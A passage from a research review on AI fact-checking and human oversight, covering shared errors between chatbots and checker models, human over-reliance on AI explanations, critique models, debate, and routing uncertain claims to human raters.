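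A source can also support something false. Gerhard Fischer is widely credited with inventing the metal detector, and his Wikipedia page is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)". But Alexander Graham Bell had already invented one in 1881, and Fischer later commercialised it. A checker that counts matching pages would probably accept the claim that Fischer was the inventor.

These problems are worse in specialist subjects. In a small trial by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT summarised ten research papers on language technology, and their checker compared the summaries with an archive of such papers. The checker found support for 73.6% of the claims, while the researchers found support for 66.2%. In Jung and colleagues' medical study, the AI judge already had the abstract of the right review, but a checker with only a search engine would have to find the review first. Song and colleagues report that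 long, complex claims make poor search queries, and specialist claims often have to be long to be accurate. "Drug A is safe with drug B" may be true only at a low dose or for patients with healthy kidneys, and a search snippet is unlikely to include either condition.

### True claims that mislead together

An AI fact-checker that splits an answer into claims and checks each one separately can miss a false implication created by putting them together. For example, an answer might say, "The hospital introduced the new drug in March. Deaths on the ward doubled by June." These sentences may both be true even if the drug didn't cause the increase in deaths. The checker would then rate the answer as fully accurate.

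Omissions can mislead in the same way. Min and colleagues include a short biography of Mary I of England whose individual facts are correct. It says that she was queen, that she lost her place in the succession and that her half-brother took the throne. It never explains how she got back into the line of succession, so the reader can't follow what happened even though the biography's precision is high.

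Larger claims would preserve such links, but they are harder to check. Song and colleagues cite the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Splitting this into smaller facts would lose the point. A search will easily confirm that Johnson was impeached, but the claim about precedent requires a historian's judgment. When people checked VeriScore's claims, one common reason for an inconclusive verdict was that the search results confirmed the parts of a claim but not the connection between them.

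### Errors that the checker shares with the chatbot

A checker is usually a language model too, trained on much the same text as the model it checks. If both have learned the same false claim, the checker will fail to flag it.

Min and colleagues found that an AI fact-checker without sources can miss most unsupported claims. When ChatGPT relied on memory to judge claims from biographies it had written, it accepted 90%, although only 58% had support. It must therefore have missed at least three quarters of the unsupported claims. It was nearly as lenient with InstructGPT's biographies, so favoring its own writing doesn't explain the result. A more likely reason is that models tend to accept plausible claims about obscure people when they don't know the facts. When given Wikipedia passages to read, ChatGPT accepted 65% of the claims from its own biographies.

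Retrieving evidence doesn't always stop a checker from accepting a false claim. One biography described the architect Samuel Oboh as Nigerian, and a Llama-based checker accepted this even when it had retrieved passages from Wikipedia, which describes him as Canadian. Min and colleagues attribute the error to a strong association between names and nationalities. It disappeared when they added a test that hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates from a collection of texts how likely that word is.

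Errors shared by a chatbot and its fact-checker can also distort a company's reported progress. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's claims are false and the checker raises no false alarms. If the checker misses one in five of the false claims, the reported error rate will be 4%. If the company switches to a checker that shares more of the chatbot's errors and misses three in five, the reported rate will fall to 2%, even though the true rate is still 5%.

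In OpenAI's tests on public questions, o3 graded both its own answers and GPT-5's. Any bias towards its own answers would have made o3 look better, so such bias can't explain why gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors. But both models come from the same company and probably learned from overlapping data, so o3 may miss errors that they share, and the true error rates of both may be higher than reported. A checker from another company would help somewhat, but it would also have been trained on the many web pages that wrongly credit Gerhard Fischer with inventing the metal detector.

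## Does an AI assistant help people check facts?

In experiments, people check facts better with an AI's help than without it, but they often do no better than the AI alone, and they tend to follow it when it is wrong. Raters working alone often miss errors because they don't look things up, and AI fact-checkers miss errors that they share with the chatbot. Letting the AI search and read while a person makes the final judgment could address both problems. It saves the rater most of the time that checking takes, and the rater can still reject a verdict that doesn't fit the evidence.

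### Passages or a verdict

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared several kinds of help. They gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them true, from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool other people. Sixteen workers saw only the claims. Another 16 also got the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, about 1,900 words per claim. A third group got a verdict and a short explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which had been given the same paragraphs. A fourth group got ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, and a fifth got its explanation together with the paragraphs.

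Workers with no help were right 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The paragraphs raised this to 73% and the explanation to 74%. Reading the explanation took 1.01 minutes per claim, against 2.53 for the paragraphs, so it looks like the better choice. The picture changes when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right:

| What the workers saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
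| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% |

ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on 22% of the claims. On those claims, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help, judging only 35% correctly. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed anything odd. The 35% is a rough figure because it comes from 16 people who each saw about four wrong verdicts, but the drop below unaided accuracy was statistically significant.

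Showing workers arguments for both sides removed most of this over-reliance. But they did no better than workers with the paragraphs, because they no longer saw a verdict that was right 78% of the time. Instead, they had to choose between two arguments from a model that could make either side sound good. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT cited Wikipedia for third place when arguing for the claim, and for fifth place when arguing against it. Fifth is correct, but a reader can't tell without the article. Workers with the paragraphs could at least look for the answer there.

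People given both the explanation and the paragraphs took 2.7 minutes per claim and were not significantly more accurate than people given only the paragraphs. In their fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues similarly found that search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust than the AI's labels, explanations and confidence.

### How good the rater has to be

Workers who read ChatGPT's explanations scored 74%. Accepting its verdict every time would have scored 78%, so on balance their own judgment made the labels worse. A short formula shows why this happens so easily. Let p be the share of the AI's verdicts that are right, a the share of right verdicts that the rater accepts, and c the share of wrong verdicts that the rater corrects. Then

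rater's accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · c

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy, p, only if

c / (1 − a) > p / (1 − p)

The left side is the rate at which the rater overturns wrong verdicts divided by the rate at which they overturn right ones. For Si and colleagues' workers, this ratio was 0.35 / 0.13, or about 2.7. With an AI that is right 78% of the time, it would have to be above 3.5.

The requirement gets much stricter as the AI improves. If 95% of its verdicts are right, the ratio has to exceed 19. A rater who corrects 35% of the wrong verdicts would then do more harm than good by overturning 2% of the right ones.

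Compared with a single explanation, showing people arguments for both sides raised their accuracy by 21 points where ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points where it was right. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer can involve a similar trade-off. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

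### Newer experiments

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 crowdworkers check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had also asked the AI for plausible errors, so about 30% of the details were wrong. Each worker could consult the full article, three passages from it, or an AI explanation.

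| Help | Time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The last column is estimated from the two before it. With 30% of answers wrong, the share of errors caught is (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, yet people with an explanation caught only about half as many errors as people with passages. A rater who accepts nearly everything still looks fairly accurate when most answers are right.

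However, the experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told the workers that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed the model to justify every answer. The model still objected to a wrong answer sometimes. A real AI fact-checker would defend fewer wrong answers, so the 40% figure shows what happens when an explanation usually defends the error, not how often that would happen in practice.

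On answers that listed or summarised several points, workers with the full article were the most accurate, though their lead over workers with passages was not statistically significant. Three passages may leave out part of what the rater needs, which could be a serious problem when a medical conclusion depends on several parts of a long review.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, got a more encouraging result by letting people open the evidence with one click. Their 208 participants saw claims from fact-checking websites, an AI's verdict on each, and two evidence documents that opened on the same page. Two thirds also got an explanation. By design, the AI was wrong on half the claims. People used its verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, and explanations made no significant difference to either figure.

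Almost two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, the evidence was behind links to other websites, and only 10% to 28% of people clicked them. Explanations still discouraged reading somewhat. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one.

Participants who didn't want to use the AI's verdict could choose "do more research" without having to do any. In a labelling project, someone has to do that research and decide. But an early version of the experiment did ask whether each claim was true, and the testers often read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. Perhaps people will read two short documents but not ten paragraphs, which would explain why evidence seemed to protect Warren and colleagues' participants better than Si and colleagues'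 workers.

Both 2026 experiments used small open models, with 14 and 20 billion parameters. A leading current model would be wrong less often, but its wrong explanations would probably be more convincing.

### Why people follow a wrong answer

When Si and colleagues asked workers to explain their decisions, two common reasons for trusting ChatGPT were that its explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted Wikipedia, and that the worker knew nothing about the subject. Both are reasonable grounds for accepting an answer from a system that is usually right, but neither helps a worker notice when it is wrong.

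Workers who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx. Such contradictions will probably become rarer as models improve. Even the small model that Wen and colleagues trained learned to keep its wrong arguments consistent, and a confident tone can make the remaining errors harder to notice.

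An explanation can also raise trust in the answer it accompanies. In Irons and colleagues' study, workers who saw explanations trusted them no more than other workers trusted the passages or the full article. But they rated their trust in the AI that had written the original answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 in the other groups.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more time and effort help people check facts with an AI. Its two studies used hard two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In Study 1, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after questioning an AI that they knew was usually but not always right. They spent about seven minutes on each question and had no access to the web. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still below the AI's own accuracy of 75%.

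Half of these people had also read the AI's arguments for both answers. They ended at 73% and the others at 69%, a difference too small to be evidence of an overall benefit. As in Si and colleagues' experiment, though, the arguments seemed to help on questions the AI got wrong.

People in Study 1 had no source to check the AI against, so in Study 2 the researchers paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to research 48 questions online, for about 20 minutes each. The freelancers first gave their own view, then read a long answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then searched. Their final labels were 74% accurate. A second group, who also got AI-written suggestions for what to look up, reached 73%, so neither group's labels were more accurate than GPT-4's own answers.

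The freelancers' confidence is more worrying than their accuracy. After searching, they were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of freelancers who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident in an answer's conclusion whenever they confirmed any of its details. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. In the vitamin C example, a rater who confirms that strawberries are a good source may then trust the 400 mg dose more.

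Having raters judge each claim separately, before seeing the AI's verdict, should reduce this effect, although neither study tested that. Results from a small comparison group give some support for working without the AI's answer. Ten people who searched the web alone also averaged 73%, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had seen an AI answer. But two others scored only 50% and 58%, and a group of ten is too small for a firm conclusion.

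### What the person knows and the AI doesn't

Bowman and colleagues reported a much better result in 2022. People answering exam questions scored 57% alone and 75% after talking to an AI assistant, while the best version of the AI scored 66% by itself. On questions about long stories, with a five-minute limit, people scored 49% alone and 77% with the assistant, while the best version of the AI scored 67%.

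The results came from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group because the experiment was meant to study people who knew less than the AI, and these two scored well above it without help (84% and 89%).

Recchia and colleagues went back to the data and found that people sent the AI fewer messages before answering an exam question correctly (4.5 on average) than before answering one wrong (5.6). A second dataset from the same team showed the same pattern. One might expect the opposite if careful questioning had been exposing the AI's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and copied the AI on the rest.

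That strategy can produce a large gain without any skill at judging the AI's arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the others. Alone, they score 55%. If the AI is right on 66% of the questions that they don't know, copying it on those gives

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.66 ≈ 80%

Now suppose the AI still scores 66% alone, but the person has no knowledge that the AI lacks. The same strategy then also scores 66%. The benefit came from the person's extra knowledge, so it shrinks as AI models learn more.

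The message counts don't prove that this happened, because hard questions also lead to longer conversations. The story questions showed no such pattern. On those questions, people reported that asking the AI for a quotation from the story and then checking it themselves worked well. They were using the AI to search a text they had no time to read. This kind of help also did well in the fact-checking experiments.

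A much larger body of evidence fits the same explanation. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to pool results from very different tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

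The average conceals a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

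Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. For example, someone who recognises a bird can see that the AI has misidentified it, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no good reason to overrule the AI. Adding explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference on average.

Most of these experiments weren't about fact-checking, and the AI systems are now old. The results also varied a lot, and Recchia and colleagues note that the overall loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Still, the split is bad news for a project that asks crowdworkers to approve or reject the verdicts of a modern AI fact-checker. GPT-5 found far more of the confirmed errors in Cecil and Freedman's medical answers than the human raters did, so the AI is better than the humans at checking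 such claims.

### Critiques find errors and invent them

An assistant can also list possible errors and leave the rater to check them. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries of stories and articles. Raters had the original text and wrote as many criticisms of each summary as they could. Those who also saw up to eight AI-written criticisms found about 50% more flaws.

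Some of the extra criticisms could have been wrong, so the researchers also used summaries in which a person had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. Raters found the flaw 45% of the time with AI help and 27% without it. The people who planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. The help therefore uncovered real errors without noticeably lowering the quality of the criticisms. However, most of the criticisms were about missing content, and the increase in factual errors found was modest.

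In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, on programs into which contractors had inserted bugs. It caught more of these bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

CriticGPT also reported more trivial problems and more bugs that didn't exist. Its longer lists included more real bugs but also more invented ones. Contractors who started from its list and deleted what they thought was wrong wrote reviews about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs. The contractors helped because they could check each reported bug against the code.

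The critic also worked outside programming. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic, since the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and some raters may have believed a false criticism. Even so, the result suggests that the original raters had missed many problems.

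Critiques may work better than verdicts because raters usually go wrong by missing errors, and critiques push them to look for errors. A verdict of "true" gives them a reason to stop looking. But critiques can also raise false alarms, which matter more as chatbots improve and make fewer errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and a critic flags 45 of them along with 5% of the true ones, or about 48. A rater who believed every flag would reject slightly more true claims than false ones.

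Debate extends the idea of criticism by having two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and attack each other's case. A person or a weaker model then decides which is right. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of this research, judges do better with a debate than with a single AI adviser that has to defend the wrong answer half the time. That adviser is a weak baseline, because a real AI fact-checker chooses the answer it finds most likely and is usually right. When weaker AI models were the judges, debate had no consistent overall advantage over an adviser that chose its own answer, although it helped when the adviser was wrong. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any such method beat this kind of adviser.

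### Experts and feedback

Domain experts should be better at rejecting bad AI advice, because they are more likely to have knowledge that the AI lacks. There is little direct evidence for this. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies of people working with AI in health care. The AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. The combination worked better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case over to the other.

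The general practitioners in Cecil and Freedman's review did a task closer to fact-checking, but they had to assume that the comments from GPT-5 and earlier reviewers were correct. The study therefore can't show how often doctors would have caught an incorrect comment.

Telling raters when they were right may be more useful than explaining the AI's reasoning. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. AI explanations were associated with human–AI teams outperforming both partners in studies where people learned the correct answers as they went along, and with losses in studies where they didn't. The studies differed in many other ways, so the link is tentative. Bowman and colleagues also revealed the correct answer after each question, but their participants' accuracy rose by less than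 one point between the first and second halves of the task.

A labelling project could test this cheaply by mixing some gold-labelled claims into the raters' work and showing them the result each time. Raters would then see where the AI tends to go wrong. But if only 5% of its verdicts are wrong, a rater would have to check about 200 randomly chosen gold-labelled claims to see ten mistakes. Choosing claims that the AI is known to get wrong would be quicker, but it might teach raters to distrust the AI too much.

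## Can people and AI together check facts better than either alone?

People who review every verdict of a good AI fact-checker often make its labels worse, because they get many chances to overrule it when it is right. Routing reduces those chances by keeping the AI's label where the AI is confident and having people judge the rest. In the main test of routing, by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and routing raised that to 89.3%. Giving the raters AI help seemed to raise it further, to 91.3%, but practice probably explains at least part of that gain.

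### Sending people the uncertain sentences

The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Trained fact-checkers had supplied the gold labels.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from fact-checks written by people. It ran 50 times on each sentence. A program threw out runs that broke the rules, for example by quoting text that wasn't in the search results, which left about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the AI's label, and the share of runs with that verdict became its confidence. If 20 of 33 verdicts are "accurate" and 13 are "inaccurate", the label is "accurate" and the confidence is 20/33, or about 0.61. Since the checker gave only those two verdicts,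 its confidence was always between 0.5 and 1.

The human raters were 475 crowdworkers, chosen for general competence rather than fact-checking skill. They could research each sentence online. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence got five or six ratings on average, and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote without explaining the difference.) The comparison put the raters at a slight disadvantage, because it counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

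Either way, the AI was better overall. But people did better on the sentences where its runs were almost evenly split. Jain and colleagues therefore set a threshold of 0.62. Above it the AI's label stood, and at or below it the people's majority vote decided. The accuracies for the larger group here follow from the published totals:

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
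| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

The AI labelled about 1,513 sentences correctly in the first row and 169 in the second, which makes 1,682 out of 1,918, or 87.7%. With routing, the 1,513 stay the same, but people get about 200 of the other 280 right. The total rises to 1,713, or 89.3%. In general,

accuracy with routing = AI's accuracy + s × (h − a)

where s is the share of sentences that go to people, and h and a are the accuracy of people and AI on those sentences. Here that is

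87.7% + 0.146 × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 89.3%

The gain of about 30 sentences is small but statistically significant, and people had to judge only 15% of the sentences to achieve it. The hypothetical medical project would cost $3.9 million with one doctor checking each claim, but about $570,000 if doctors checked only 15% of the claims.

By the same figures, the AI mislabelled about 236 sentences, and 125 of those mistakes were above the threshold, so routing would not have sent them to a person. Even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

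### Evidence without a verdict

The AI's research might still help people on the sentences where its verdicts are weak. To find out, Jain and colleagues recruited ten separate groups averaging 72 raters. One group worked unaided, and the other nine each saw a different selection of the AI's output:

- One saw only the search results.
- One saw the search results plus the quotations that the AI had picked out as evidence.
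- Six saw various combinations of evidence with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores.
- One saw a "debate", in which two full outputs argued for opposite verdicts.

Only the search results with quoted evidence were significantly better than no help. The table compares this form of help with one that also showed the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The figures are for individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences, and the 45% is estimated from the rest of its row.

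| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points where the AI was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. That would be a large net gain with an AI that is right 88% of the time. But the AI is right on only 60% of the sentences that routing selects, so most of the gain disappears. The best kind of help therefore depends on which cases people get, and a developer who tests an assistant on ordinary sentences may choose the wrong kind.

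Showing raters only the evidence did not reduce their accuracy when the AI was wrong, perhaps because a quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Earlier experiments also found that passages mislead people less than explanations do.

On these sentences, people who saw the AI's verdict with a confidence score over-relied on it, even though the interface described the AI's confidence as low. Among people who saw only the verdict, over-reliance was not statistically significant. Raters shown a debate also avoided over-reliance, but they scored only 64.9%, perhaps because they had twice as much text to read as any other group and ignored it.

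The case for evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Evidence did significantly better than the debate and the verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the other six forms of help. It also differed from no help (p = 0.023), but if none of the nine forms had any effect, there would still be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one difference that clear.

Another experiment offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their labels were correct. With the bonus, raters were 72.4% accurate with evidence and 68.9% accurate without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus did not eliminate over-reliance on the AI's verdicts. It did raise unaided accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%, so some of the raters' mistakes on hard sentences came from lack of effort.

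### How much of the 91.3% was practice?

The ten groups were too small to give each sentence a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues ran the evidence version again with 264 people. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which produced the total of 91.3%. They found the difference between this total and the first round's 89.3% significant.

However, this round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some of its raters had already practised the task. The comparison with the first round can't separate the effect of that practice from the effect of having the AI's evidence.

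A later round can, because it tested practised raters with and without help at the same time. Each of its four groups had about 470 people. Unaided individuals were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. With routing at 0.62, the totals were:

| What the practised raters saw | Accuracy with routing |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
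| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Showing the evidence raised accuracy by 0.2 points, or about four sentences. Showing everything, including the confidence score, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, a statistically significant drop. All four versions were still more accurate than the AI alone, so routing uncertain sentences to people helped more consistently than giving those people assistance.

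Unaided raters in this round scored one point below the 91.3%, but the gap doesn't cleanly measure what evidence adds. Each sentence got fewer ratings than in the earlier rounds, 3.6 on average, and majority votes make more mistakes with fewer raters. Individual accuracy doesn't depend on the number of ratings. On the uncertain sentences, it was 75.1% in the round that produced the 91.3% and 74.1% for practised raters with no help. The evidence seems to have helped newcomers about as much as experience helps other raters.

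Practice may not be the only reason raters did better in the later round. Weaker raters may have dropped out between rounds, and some of those who stayed had worked on other fact-checking projects in the meantime. The cause hardly matters to a developer, because a labelling project that keeps the same people for months will have experienced raters. The later round is therefore the better guide to what such a project can expect.

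None of the raters were domain experts, so the study can't show whether doctors would gain more than crowdworkers from routing, or less from quoted evidence.

### Does routing work on new questions?

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the results. They tried many values on the 1,918 sentences, and 0.62 was among the best. This makes routing look better than it is, since 0.62 may have done well partly by chance.

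This probably doesn't affect the result much. Combining people and AI also beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 0.74. The AI was 60.5% accurate on the sentences it handed over, close to its own confidence of 50% to 62%, so the threshold hadn't just selected sentences on which the AI happened to do unusually badly. The later round used new ratings with the same threshold, but it reused the sentences and AI labels, so a proper test still needs new sentences.

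Rishub Jain, a joint first author on the DeepMind study, led two follow-up studies. In the first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used questions about facts, long texts, science and deception. They set the thresholds for routing questions between people and AI on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 68.9% alone, and people scored 49.9%. Routing scored 69.3%, a gain over the model alone that was too small to distinguish from chance.

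The result was better on the factual questions, which call for a web search. Routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, almost exactly the gain in the DeepMind study. But with only 180 questions, that is just three more correct answers.

Shi and colleagues tested routing in 260 set-ups, with different tasks, AI models, kinds of help and measures of confidence. On average, even the best routing rule for each set-up scored 0.3 points lower than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Their results on 240 test questions from the same factual source give detail that this average leaves out. The last column is the score of a perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either the people or the AI has it.

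| AI model | AI alone | People alone | Routing | Perfect router |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.2% | 80.4% | 88.3–89.6% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.2% | 80.4% | 85.0–86.2% | 91.2% |

The people and the questions are the same in both rows. Routing added four or five points to the weaker AI and essentially nothing to the stronger one. The Sonnet result is the best evidence that routing can work with a rule set in advance, and the Gemini result suggests that a better AI may leave little for the same raters to add. (In both studies people answered questions, which isn't quite the same as judging a sentence that someone else wrote.)

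Some of the researchers have since left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial $11 million grant. It plans to spend its first six months building better judges by combining people and AI. It would help if an independent team also tested routing on fact-checking.

### When routing can help

Routing works only if the AI's confidence is low when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues describe this as calibration. A checker is well calibrated if, for instance, about 60% of the labels it gives with 60% confidence are right. Their checker was fairly close to well calibrated.

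A checker's confidence scores also have to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which calibration alone doesn't ensure. A checker that is right 88% of the time and reports 88% confidence for every sentence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which sentences to send to people. Shi and colleagues measured this separation by comparing the confidence scores of a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. Sonnet's confidence was higher for the right answer 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, compared with 50% by chance. Adjusting the scores to improve calibration didn't necessarily improve the separation.

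Running a checker 50 times measures only how consistent its answers are. If the checker repeats a common mistake, such as crediting Gerhard Fischer with inventing the metal detector, all 50 runs may agree and no person will see the claim. In the DeepMind study, the sentences and the checker both came from Gemini models, which makes shared errors more likely.

The other requirement is that people and AI make different mistakes. Suppose people are right and the AI wrong on a share Ω of the cases, and the AI is right and people wrong on a share R. Shi and colleagues show that the largest possible gain over the better of the two is

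min(Ω, R)

People were right and Gemini was wrong on only 4.1% of the factual questions (at least one was right on 93.3%, and Gemini was right on 89.2%). If their mistakes had been unrelated, that share would have been about 8.7%, because people were right on 80.4% of all questions and Gemini was wrong on 10.8%. People and Gemini often got the same questions wrong. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 10% of the questions, which left far more room for people to help.

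A second AI could take the place of paid people, but it may repeat the first one's mistakes. Across all of Shi and colleagues' tasks, the correlation between errors was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 for an AI and people. A perfect router would have scored 74.9% with the two AI models and 78% to 79% with people and one model. People can therefore be more useful than a second AI even when they are less accurate.

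Showing raters an AI's suggested answers can remove that advantage. When raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, in random order and with a short rationale for each, their majority vote was right on 20.6% of the questions Sonnet had got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. On the factual test questions, overall accuracy fell from 80.4% to 53.3%. Much of the drop was probably because the assistant suggesting the answers had no web search, but raters were free to ignore its suggestions and mostly didn't.

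There are also hints that people and AI are suited to different questions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that people did well on questions that a single search could answer, while the AI was good at those that required several linked facts. Shi and colleagues had a language model use such patterns to assign questions to people or AI, but this did no better overall than either alone. Patterns found in one set of questions may not hold in another.

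A developer therefore has to check that routing helps on its own material, and keep checking as the AI and the raters improve. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues calculated that reliably detecting a gain like the one in the DeepMind study takes about 1,500 gold-labelled items. It is cheaper to buy gold labels only for claims below the threshold, because routing changes nothing above it. The developer then only has to test whether people beat the AI on those claims, and 280 sentences were enough to show that they did. This test can't detect the AI's confident errors, so some gold labels should still go to a random sample of the claims that the AI kept.

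### Routing preference labels

The same idea can reduce the human work in preference training. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, sent people only the preference labels that an AI had probably got wrong. Their method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, doesn't ask the AI how confident it is. It looks for labels that don't fit the pattern of the others:

1. A general model such as GPT-4o reads every pair of answers and labels one as better.
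2. The developers train a reward model on those labels.
3. The reward model scores both answers in each pair. The gap is the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other.
4. A large positive gap means that the label fits what the reward model has learned, so it stands. The method reverses labels with a strongly negative gap automatically. People relabel pairs from the next part of the ranking, where the gap is still low.
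5. The developers train a new reward model on the human labels, which count several times over, and on the AI labels that fit well. They leave out most of the doubtful ones, then go back to step 3.

To save more work, the researchers ran this loop on a random quarter of the data and then used the final reward model to label everything. Each round used human labels for 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset.

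This method appears to greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. On Anthropic's public preference data, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate. With human labels for 6% of the data, roughly 9,700 pairs, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on separate test pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, human labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Choosing pairs this way improved accuracy per human label 16 times as much as choosing them at random on the first dataset, and five times as much on the second. These gains depended on the choice of training data in step 5. In one test without the extra weight for human labels or the filter on doubtful labels, accuracy was almost unchanged at about 76% after five rounds of human labeling, compared with 88% when both were used.

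Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues then trained small models with DPO. On the Anthropic data, the model trained on these labels beat the starting model in 58.1% of comparisons, compared with 55.7% for a model trained only on human labels. An AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the comparisons.

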